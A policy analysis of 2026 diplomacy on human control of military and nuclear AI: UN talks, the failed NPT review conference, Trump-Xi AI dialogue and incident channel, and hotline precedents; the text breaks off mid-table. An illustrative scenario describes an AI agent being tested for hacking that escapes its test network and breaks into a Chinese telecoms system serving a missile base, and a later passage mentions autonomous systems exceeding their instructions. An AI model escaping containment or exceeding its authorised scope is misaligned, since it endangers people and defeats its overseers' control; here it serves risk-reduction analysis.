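Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a text. In November 2026 those talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and adds that states left open whether any future measures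 would be legally binding. A text agreed this way has the consent of the states that make the weapons, but those states can withhold consent until most of its content is removed.

The members of the nuclear ban treaty have no trouble agreeing because none of them has nuclear weapons. At the close of their conference in New York in early December 2026, the treaty's 75 members called for human control of nuclear weapons in view of the risks of AI, according to the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend. The appeal keeps the issue in public view but adds little to the pressure from resolution 80/23, which had already received 118 votes.

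Mexico could learn more from a future vote by requesting a separate vote on the demand for human control. The United States, Britain and France would then have to choose between supporting a principle they already profess and opposing it in public. China would have to decide whether the human control that Xi accepted over the decision to use nuclear weapons should extend to the systems that warn him. Adding a sentence on AI's uses in network security and maintenance would remove the Western powers' main stated objection. They might still vote against the rest, but other states would then know whether the dispute was about human control or about who writes the rule.

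## Nuclear arms talks after New START and the 2026 treaty conference

The governments that would have to agree on any rule for AI in nuclear command have nearly stopped negotiating about nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China refused to join talks on what should follow. In May, a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members considered a paragraph on human control but dropped it.

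### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and counted every bomber as one warhead. It also let each side inspect the other's bases and required both to exchange data. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits.

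New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 left no "legally binding, verifiable agreements between nuclear-weapon States" on the size or deployment of their arsenals, according to a paper by twelve governments posted by the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Governments that no longer receive declared data have to rely more on their own satellites and on software to interpret the images, which gives them another reason to use AI in intelligence.

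Russia had offered to respect New START's limits for one more year, and China urged Washington to consider the offer. In a statement on 1 May, the United States (2026) blamed Russia's "unlawful purported suspension" for undermining the treaty. It said President Trump wanted the next agreement to include "not one, but both nuclear peers", meaning Russia and China.

### Who should cut first

Whether China is a nuclear peer depends on whether one counts warheads or launchers. Its usable warhead stockpile is about a sixth the size of America's. But it has about 550 strategic launchers, including silos it has not yet filled, while the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*. American officials worry about the missiles China could soon arm, while Chinese diplomats point to its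 smaller stockpile.

These two ways of counting lead to incompatible treaties. If New START's ceiling applied equally to all three countries, China could increase its deployed warheads about 45-fold from 34, SIPRI's uncertain estimate, without breaking the agreement, so the United States has little reason to sign. A freeze at present numbers would prevent that increase, but China has little reason to sign a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent.

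China says the states with the largest arsenals should make further cuts, "thereby creating conditions for other Nuclear Weapon States to join". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026) gives no figure for how deep the cuts must be, so Beijing can decide for itself when the condition has been met. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that China also backed calls for arrangements to follow New START. China would benefit from limits on the United States and Russia without accepting any itself. But it has 620 warheads and they each have thousands, so it has some reason to ask them to cut first.

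The United States argues that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate, and that a deal with Russia alone would leave China's arsenal, the fastest-growing, without limits. Washington therefore proposed "multilateral strategic stability" talks. Sun Xiaobo, China's senior arms control diplomat, replied on 29 April that "China has no interest in them". He also accused the United States of trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

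American and Chinese arms control officials held one round of direct consultations in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi still agreed in Lima to a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which did not require China to disclose or count anything. Technical talks on AI would require more of Beijing, and another dispute over Taiwan could interrupt them just as easily.

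The dispute had seen no progress by June 2026. Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in mid-May and received "a very positive response", but he would not say that anyone had made a commitment. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the conditions for a substantive strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

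### The treaty and the five recognised powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promise to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea says it has left.

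The members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The document does not amend the treaty, but its influence lasts, and in 2026 governments were still arguing over promises made in 1995, 2000 and 2010. A sentence on human control would have given every member, including Russia and China, the same wording to cite for decades.

Britain, France and the United States had raised the subject at the previous conference, in 2022, in a joint paper on responsible practices for nuclear powers. In it they promised to keep humans in control of all critical actions, a promise the Seoul blueprint later repeated. The European Union's *EU Statement* to the 2026 conference welcomed the promise.

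On 1 May 2026 Britain, speaking for all three, reaffirmed the promise and added that the ultimate decision "should never be delegated to artificial intelligence", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The addition names AI but, like the Lima statement, covers only the final decision. All three had voted against resolution 80/23 five months earlier, so the statement suggests that they had objected to Mexico's text rather than the principle.

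The five recognised powers also meet among themselves in what diplomats call the P5 process. These meetings began in 2007 and have produced modest results, such as a shared glossary of nuclear terms. In January 2022 the five governments jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the talks have since stalled but remain a crucial route to small steps on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication.

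At the 2026 conference, the United States said it had recently given proposals on transparency and risk reduction to the other four nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. Britain, France and the United States publicly suggested that all five notify one another of ballistic missile and space launches. The three also promised to revive the five-country process during their consecutive terms as chair. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, it was unclear how the American plan for strategic stability talks differed from the meetings the five already had.

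Russia had wanted the nuclear powers to discuss AI among themselves before any General Assembly debate, and the P5 process is also the obvious place for that discussion. New Zealand's delegate urged China and the United States in particular to get past their "standoffs over formats and agenda".

### Human control in five texts

The conference opened in New York on 27 April. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May and revised it four times.

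| Text | Date | What it contained on human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 May | effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures to reduce risks from emerging technologies |
| First revision | 13 May | a new reference to risks from "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Second revision | 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; reduction of AI risks |
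| Third revision | 21 May | no mention of human control or AI; only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Fourth revision | 22 May | the same approach as the third |

According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), many governments supported the first draft's language, but several wanted it to mention decisions on nuclear use explicitly. The request was reasonable because human control "over nuclear weapons" could mean little more than guards, locks and launch crews, and a country could have all of those while software judged whether an attack was under way. Resolution 80/23 had been clearer because it named the command systems.

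The first draft went further than the Lima sentence in another respect. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the draft also called for measures against the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with command systems. China has reason to fear both, so it stood to gain from that passage.

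Support for human control was broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement (a group of about 120 mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. The paragraph therefore attracted at least one American ally, South Korea, that had abstained on the earlier text, resolution 80/23. Cambodia said that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system. Costa Rica argued that international humanitarian law requires people to make decisions affecting human life and dignity.

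Russia called the reference unnecessary. Sethi and Samudra paraphrase the Russian delegation instead of quoting it, so it is hard to tell whether Moscow thought the principle too obvious to state or the treaty the wrong place to state it. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in InDepthNews (2026) that Russia had blocked the language on AI and nuclear command and insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". In 2025 Russia had objected that the subject was premature, which is hard to reconcile with calling it unnecessary, though either objection is a way to avoid a commitment.

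The third revision dropped the paragraph. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, counts 45 operative paragraphs in that revision, down from 93 in the previous one, and 7 preamble clauses, down from 19. Viet merged some passages and cut others, including a request that the United States and Russia voluntarily keep to New START's limits. He also reduced a list of concrete steps, such as keeping alert levels as low as feasible, to a call to "explore voluntary measures".

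### What the American and Chinese delegations said

The United States supported human control through the joint statement that Britain read out, but its own statement that day did not mention AI. At the end of the conference the American delegate said his government had been "prepared to join the consensus document that was produced in revision 4". That revision no longer mentioned human control, so the United States was willing to drop the subject.

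In its main statement on disarmament, China criticised missile defence and the stationing of nuclear weapons abroad and called for a treaty on no first use, but did not mention AI. On 18 May, when the second revision still included human control, the Chinese delegate said he was waiting for instructions from Beijing and that "all of us should make deletions from the new text". In his opening comments, recorded in another United Nations (2026) transcript, he did not say which passages should be deleted.

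China objected to particular passages, such as one that called on the nuclear powers to "multilateralize future arms control frameworks", because it sounded like the American proposal. But the Arms Control Association's detailed reports on the second and third weeks record no objection to the paragraph on human control from China, the United States, Britain or France. The most natural explanation is that Beijing did not strongly object to the paragraph but saw no reason to defend it against Moscow. This fits Jake Sullivan's account of the long delay before Lima, since he thought China disliked being publicly set apart from Russia.

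### Why the conference failed

Disagreement over Iran was the main reason the conference ended without a final document on 22 May. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and 2026. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the text no longer criticised the attacks. In the last version, only the paragraph on Iran was in brackets, which usually mark text that states have not agreed on.

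*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how Viet chose not to put the text forward, which spared the objectors from having to block it in public. Viet had seen that there was no consensus to block, and he told reporters, "No one blocked consensus." The American delegate nevertheless accused Iran of holding the treaty's members hostage.

The document might have failed even with an agreement on Iran. The last version also dropped the passages on North Korea's weapons and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected, and their removal angered South Korea, Japan and several European governments. The United States then tried to get the section on improving the review process adopted as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed that, and China's delegate called it a "selective approach".

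Hostility between the great powers does not always prevent consensus. Chatham House points to the 1985 conference, where the American and Soviet governments worked together to reach it even though their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. In 2026, the text on human control had been dropped before the dispute between Washington and Tehran blocked agreement. If the two governments had settled their differences, the members would have adopted a final document without that text.

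### A bargaining chip or one objection

The nuclear-armed states had resisted Mexico's resolution in the autumn, and in the spring they would not accept even softer wording. Sethi and Samudra infer from the deletion that these states want to keep the question of human responsibility open as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations".

How the five behaved on other subjects supports this to some extent. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* adds that they cut any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. Sethi and Samudra also trace how concern about "any use" of nuclear weapons became concern about "nuclear war", which they think implies that some uses might be tolerable. The phrase on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, which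 replaced the one on human control, also addressed the complaint that Britain, France and the United States had made about resolution 80/23.

But a government cannot easily win concessions for a promise it has already made. Three of the five nuclear-weapon states had restated their promise at the conference three weeks before the deletion and asked for nothing in return. Xi had accepted a narrower version in 2024. Only Russia could plausibly have been withholding a commitment to human control in order to trade it, and Sethi and Samudra identify no concession that it wanted in exchange. The deletion is also weak evidence of a plan, because Viet cut more than half of the operative paragraphs in the same revision.

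One government's objection under the consensus rule may partly explain why the language on human control was dropped, but a single objection did not always succeed. The United States tried to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but a large majority kept it in the final draft. The sentence on Iran stayed in despite Iran's refusal to accept it, because the United States would not give it up. Human control had many supporters, including three nuclear powers, but apparently none of them made it a condition of agreement.

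The deletion therefore probably happened more because the issue was a low priority than because of strategy. If the nuclear powers were saving the issue for a trade, other states would have to find out what they wanted in return. If most of them did not care enough to argue with Russia, a negotiation without Russia could succeed with little new effort, and the Lima statement is an example. A text for all five would be harder to agree on, because China has so far accepted such a text only with the United States and would now have to accept one with Russia present. The treaty's members will hold their next preparatory meeting in Vienna in 2028 and their next review conference in 2031.

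## The 2026 summits and the channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and decided to reopen government talks on AI, while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were failing to agree in New York. In Washington in September, the two leaders set up a regular dialogue and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions. These are the only publicly known official talks on AI between the two governments, and they barely touch nuclear command.

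### Beijing and the two meanings of strategic stability

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Both governments then described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu explains in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that they gave the phrase different meanings. The White House tied it to "fairness and reciprocity" and focused mostly on trade. Foreign Minister Wang Yi attached political conditions, under which the two countries keep competition within "proper limits", accept each other's political system, respect China's "core interests" and honour the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982. Those communiqués set out the basis of the relationship and the American position on Taiwan. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, while the White House left it out of its fact sheet.

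American strategists usually use "strategic stability" in a narrower, military sense. If Washington sold Taiwan a batch of anti-ship missiles, the sale would not affect stability in this sense, because the United States and China would be as able to retaliate with nuclear weapons as before. But it would damage stability in Wang's sense, and China could respond by suspending the AI talks, as it suspended the arms control consultations in July 2024. If China loaded missiles into another hundred silos, American planners would call that destabilising, but it would break none of Wang's conditions.

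Liu calls the ambiguity "mutually useful", and it probably did make the talks easier to start. It would be less useful in a crisis, when each government could accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other does not think it made. The wording has kept changing. In the Chinese list of results from September, the relationship rests on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity".

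Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). This in effect revived the Geneva talks of May 2024, for which the Trump administration had never scheduled a second round. CNAS had urged Trump to reaffirm the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but neither Liu nor Fudan reports that the presidents repeated it.

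### What changed Washington's mind

Shortly before the Beijing meeting, Bessent gave a technical reason, saying that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". He wanted a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. As Fudan University points out, focusing on that threat moved the talks away from military competition between the two governments. It also made the talks easier to accept, since neither side had to discuss its own forces.

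He added that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". Chinese commentators said Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, as Asia Times (2026) reported. Those partnerships cannot have prompted the talks, because the presidents had agreed to them two months earlier. The commentators' argument is more convincing if it rests only on how close Chinese models are to American ones. According to Fudan, the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on a widely used ranking in March 2026. If Chinese models can do nearly everything that American ones can, American safeguards alone will not keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands.

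Warnings from the AI companies came later. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September that they were slowing development, and that OpenAI asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns. These warnings cannot explain the decision in May, though they may have helped the idea of an incident channel.

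Trump's view seems to have changed less than his government's policy. On the day Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had given nearly the same reason when it voted in December 2025 against the UN's informal talks on military AI. It apparently objects much less to discussing AI with China alone.

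### Washington and the dialogue

Officials settled most of the September results before Xi arrived. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. But the two teams instead discussed AI during a weekend of trade consultations in New York, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

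After the summit, the two governments published separate lists of outcomes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

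The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Asked about this the next day, China's foreign ministry said it took the American position seriously and respected the American term, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). But it kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same answer. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that an American announcement of agreement can match the Chinese position only loosely, which is a reason to read American announcements about Shenzhen with care.

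The Chinese readout of the presidents' meeting included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees a similarity to the Lima wording, but the September wording is much less exact because it doesn't specify any decision that humans must control. Keeping AI under human control could mean only that an engineer can switch a program off. The Chinese list of results mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran.

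### Shenzhen and an unconfirmed understanding

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Lawder and Chiacu report that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

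Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout, does not confirm it. According to the readout, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons either.

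| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | stability based on "fairness and reciprocity"; Trump and Bessent speak of AI guardrails and a protocol | stability that includes respect for "core interests"; foreign ministry confirms AI talks on 19 May |
| Washington, September | dialogue on super intelligence, next exchange "by November 2026"; channel for "SI incidents" | dialogue on AI, next exchange "in November 2026"; channel for "AI incidents"; AI "must be kept under human control" |
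| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control"; an action plan for the relationship |

Bessent could still be right despite Beijing's silence. Xi could have accepted the idea easily, because China told a UN conference in 2021 that relevant weapon systems must be under human control. In Lima, the first Chinese account also left out two points on AI, but the foreign ministry supplied them within hours. Beijing does not appear to have made a similar addition this time. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

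If Beijing confirmed Bessent's wording, the promise would be broader but weaker than the Lima sentence. It would cover conventional war as well as nuclear strikes, which are plainly major military actions. But "involved" is a lower standard than "control". An officer who had 20 seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a model would be involved, and so would a technician who turned the system on. The phrase "military decisions that SI makes" even implies that the machine makes the decision and a human takes some part in it.

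The word "major" leaves another gap. The United States might use interceptors in orbit to stop missiles soon after launch. These would have about three minutes to hit a solid-fuel missile while its engines burn. A government could let software fire them and argue that shooting down a missile is defence, not a major action. China would probably disagree if, during a crisis, the software mistook a Chinese satellite launch for a missile and fired on it.

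According to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". By Beijing's definition of strategic stability, that may have been the most valuable sentence in the Shenzhen readout, although it had nothing to do with AI. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. To write it, they would have to decide whether the plan is about weapons, Taiwan or both.

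### The November exchange and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and ways of communicating, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". A week later the talks had not happened. There seems to have been no public report of a separate session by early December, and the Chinese readout does not mention one. The governments may have counted their conversations around the summit as the exchange. If so, they published no result from it beyond Xi's general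 sentence and Bessent's interview.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two men holding hands and briefly hugging while their governments remained at odds over chips and export controls.

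They were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Lawder and Chiacu expected that meeting to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of a tariff truce. Neither government had publicly promised a result on AI there. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

### Trade negotiators in charge

Bessent and the Treasury lead the dialogue on the American side. His counterpart in the September talks was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations. Fudan University, citing Reuters, explains that the trade teams took over AI because they already met often and had a stable way of communicating. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department had led the earlier Geneva talks for Washington and treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, according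 to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing saw the Geneva talks more as a pillar of the whole relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington.

Trade officials who speak every few weeks are more likely to sustain a dialogue than diplomats who met once. They are also well placed to discuss commercial models. But they do not run warning centres or command missiles, and their job is to bargain. A Chinese negotiator can offer help on AI safety in return for chips, and an American one can threaten to withhold them. Once the subjects are linked, a tariff dispute could interrupt the exchange of warnings.

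The planned memorandum between the militaries is a better place than Bessent's dialogue for anything that concerns nuclear forces, because the officers who would sign it are closer to those forces. China's Central Military Commission has no visible part in the dialogue.

### One incident, from detection to reply

The governments have described the channel only in outline. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had specified what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds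 Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement identifies who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A hypothetical case shows why these details matter. During a week of tension over Taiwan, an American company is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers. The agent gets out through the test network's faulty internet connection and enters the systems of a Chinese telecoms provider, whose cables also carry messages for a missile base.

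| Hours and minutes | What happens | What the governments have left open |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent enters the provider's systems | what counts as an incident |
| 0:40 | Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and tell the military | whether China may use the channel to ask for an explanation |
| 1:00 | The company finds the fault, stops the agent and calls Washington | whether companies must report, and to which office |
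| 2:15 | American officials confirm the story and approve an alert | how serious an incident has to be |
| 2:30 | The alert arrives in Beijing | who receives it, and in which language |
| 3:15 | It reaches the officers responsible for the base | whether the channel connects to the military at all |
| 5:00 | Beijing replies that the intrusion has stopped | whether the receiver has to reply |

For more than two and a half hours, Chinese officers know that someone in America has broken into a network that serves their missiles, and they have no innocent explanation for it. They could reasonably suspect an attempt to cut the base off before an attack, and they might send launchers out of their garrisons or ask for a higher alert level. The message would come too late to prevent those steps but could still help reverse them.

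The channel would not help with a false missile warning, which leaves leaders only minutes. Washington could send a short first notice at 1:10, before anyone had confirmed the cause. That would save 80 minutes, but some notices would turn out to be mistaken.

A useful alert would contain details that the other side can check, such as the time of the intrusion, the addresses it came from and the machines it reached. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records instead of relying entirely on Washington's account. But the details would also reveal how capable the American model was, and might point China to a weakness that American intelligence agencies would rather leave unfixed. Officials on both sides would therefore be tempted to send less than the other side needs.

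They would also have to consider whether the other side would believe them. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials think such an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect an American alert after 80 percent of accidents, and a false alert meant as cover after 20 percent of attacks. When an alert arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

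If no alert comes, the chance falls to 20 percent. If they expected false alerts as often as true ones, an alert would leave the chance at 50 percent, where it started. The channel's value therefore depends on each side's record of using it honestly. Having a channel also creates a new risk. If a company fails to notice its own accident, its government's silence can look like a sign of guilt.

The two countries might not even agree on what to report. Lonergan writes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing could regard an American model that spread political rumours among Chinese users as a serious incident, while Washington would almost certainly call that free speech.

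### The Soviet precedents

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype link. Its written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk that leaders would mishear each other. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) illustrates why the two governments wanted it with an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give urgent telegrams to a messenger and hope he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The governments agreed on the hotline in 1963, and their leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

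The hotline gave leaders a way to communicate but left it to them to decide when. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required each side to notify the other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. It had to announce in advance any missile launch that would extend beyond its territory towards the other country.

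The 2026 announcements resemble the 1963 hotline more than the 1971 agreement because they provide for a connection without specifying when anyone must use it. The 1971 agreement includes a duty to report interference with warning systems. A similar clause between Washington and Beijing would cover the imagined intrusion, whether or not AI had caused it, if the cables carried warning data. In 2024, Ruhl suggested that the two countries sign an AI version of the 1971 agreement and, if they preferred, send the messages over existing lines.

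The comparison has limits. Governments owned all the nuclear weapons and usually knew when they had lost or damaged one. An AI incident may begin inside a company that has not noticed it or does not want to report it, and engineers may argue for days about whether the model or a human user caused it.

### The calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a direct telephone link between their militaries since 2008. The record of these links is mixed. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the military link to reassure his Chinese counterpart: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

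In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the line to speak to China's defence minister, but Beijing refused the call. Ruhl writes that the Chinese party-state has a history of ignoring such tools even in a crisis, and sceptics can fairly ask why an AI channel would be different.

Part of the explanation is probably how Beijing makes decisions. Until Xi and the Central Military Commission have settled on a position, a minister or general has nothing safe to say, and after the recent purges few officers would want to improvise. As a result, nobody on the Chinese side has permission to take a call in the first hours of a crisis, when it would do the most good. Chinese officials also object on political grounds, because they suspect that reliable crisis lines make American forces more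 willing to operate close to China's coast.

Supporters of the channel answer that people learn to use such lines through practice. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. American and Soviet hotline operators sent each other test messages every hour, so the equipment worked and the staff knew the routine. Officials could build a similar routine by exchanging alerts about small AI incidents, such as a stolen model or a flaw in both countries' software. A Chinese official who had answered 30 minor alerts would have a procedure for the next one, and perhaps standing permission to acknowledge it.

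This argument is sensible but has a weakness. Routine use trains the people who staff a line, but leaders decide whether to talk during a confrontation, and a good record of handling small faults may not affect their decision. The evidence cannot settle the question because, as Ruhl concedes, most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

The channel Bessent described does have one advantage over a telephone. In the balloon incident, the United States wanted an explanation and needed China to pick up. If the United States sent an alert about one of its own models, somebody in Beijing would only have to read it for it to work. The unanswered calls are a stronger objection to relying on the channel when an American agency finds a Chinese AI agent in its network and asks for an explanation. China would then have to reply, and perhaps admit a mistake, before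 Xi had decided what to say.

### Lonergan's case for modest expectations

Between the September and November summits, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to judge them by whether they reduce secrecy and help the rivals avoid accidental escalation.

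Her classification is right for everything the two governments jointly announced in September. It is also a fairer way to judge the channel, which looks weak compared with a treaty like New START but may be worth having if the governments use it to explain even one frightening accident in time. It was easy to agree to, and a government that fears "global governance" can use it without accepting any limit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave ABC News the main reason to expect no more for now. She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to their competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together.

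The rule in Bessent's account of Shenzhen, that no major operation may start without a human, does not fit her categories. It would limit how armed forces use AI, which makes it closer to arms control than a telephone line is. But it has no shared text, no definition of "major" and no means of checking compliance, and only one side has announced it. It is at most the beginning of a norm, and it is weaker than the Lima sentence, which both governments published.

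Confidence-building also works only on dangers that neither side wants, such as an escaped AI agent or a corrupted warning feed. It would not ease China's fear of American software that finds Chinese missile launchers, because that software alarms Beijing most when it works as intended. Washington would have no incident to report, and a message accurately explaining the program would make China's fears worse.

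## Proposals for a fuller agreement and how it could be checked

The incident channel gives Washington and Beijing a way to explain an accident, but it does not prohibit any actions. About two weeks before the September summit, two members of the Track II dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed rules that would prohibit some. Their views appeared together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A week later, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals, according to Baptista and Chen (2026) in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

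### The September proposals, clause by clause

**No AI decision to use nuclear weapons.** Jiang wants an explicit red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. This is close to the Lima sentence but names AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find this scenario easy to disavow but have not formally renounced it. The word "independently" could still allow a machine to launch under conditions a leader set in advance. The clause also covers only the decision, while Shanahan sees a growing consensus that human judgment must govern the execution of a launch too.

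**No autonomous attack on the other side's nuclear command.** Jiang would forbid AI to attack these systems on its own. Sisson would give humans sole authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on them. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the country under attack might not know whether its rival had ordered the attack. Under both versions a president could still order it. Two other proposals are stricter in some ways and looser in others:

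| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
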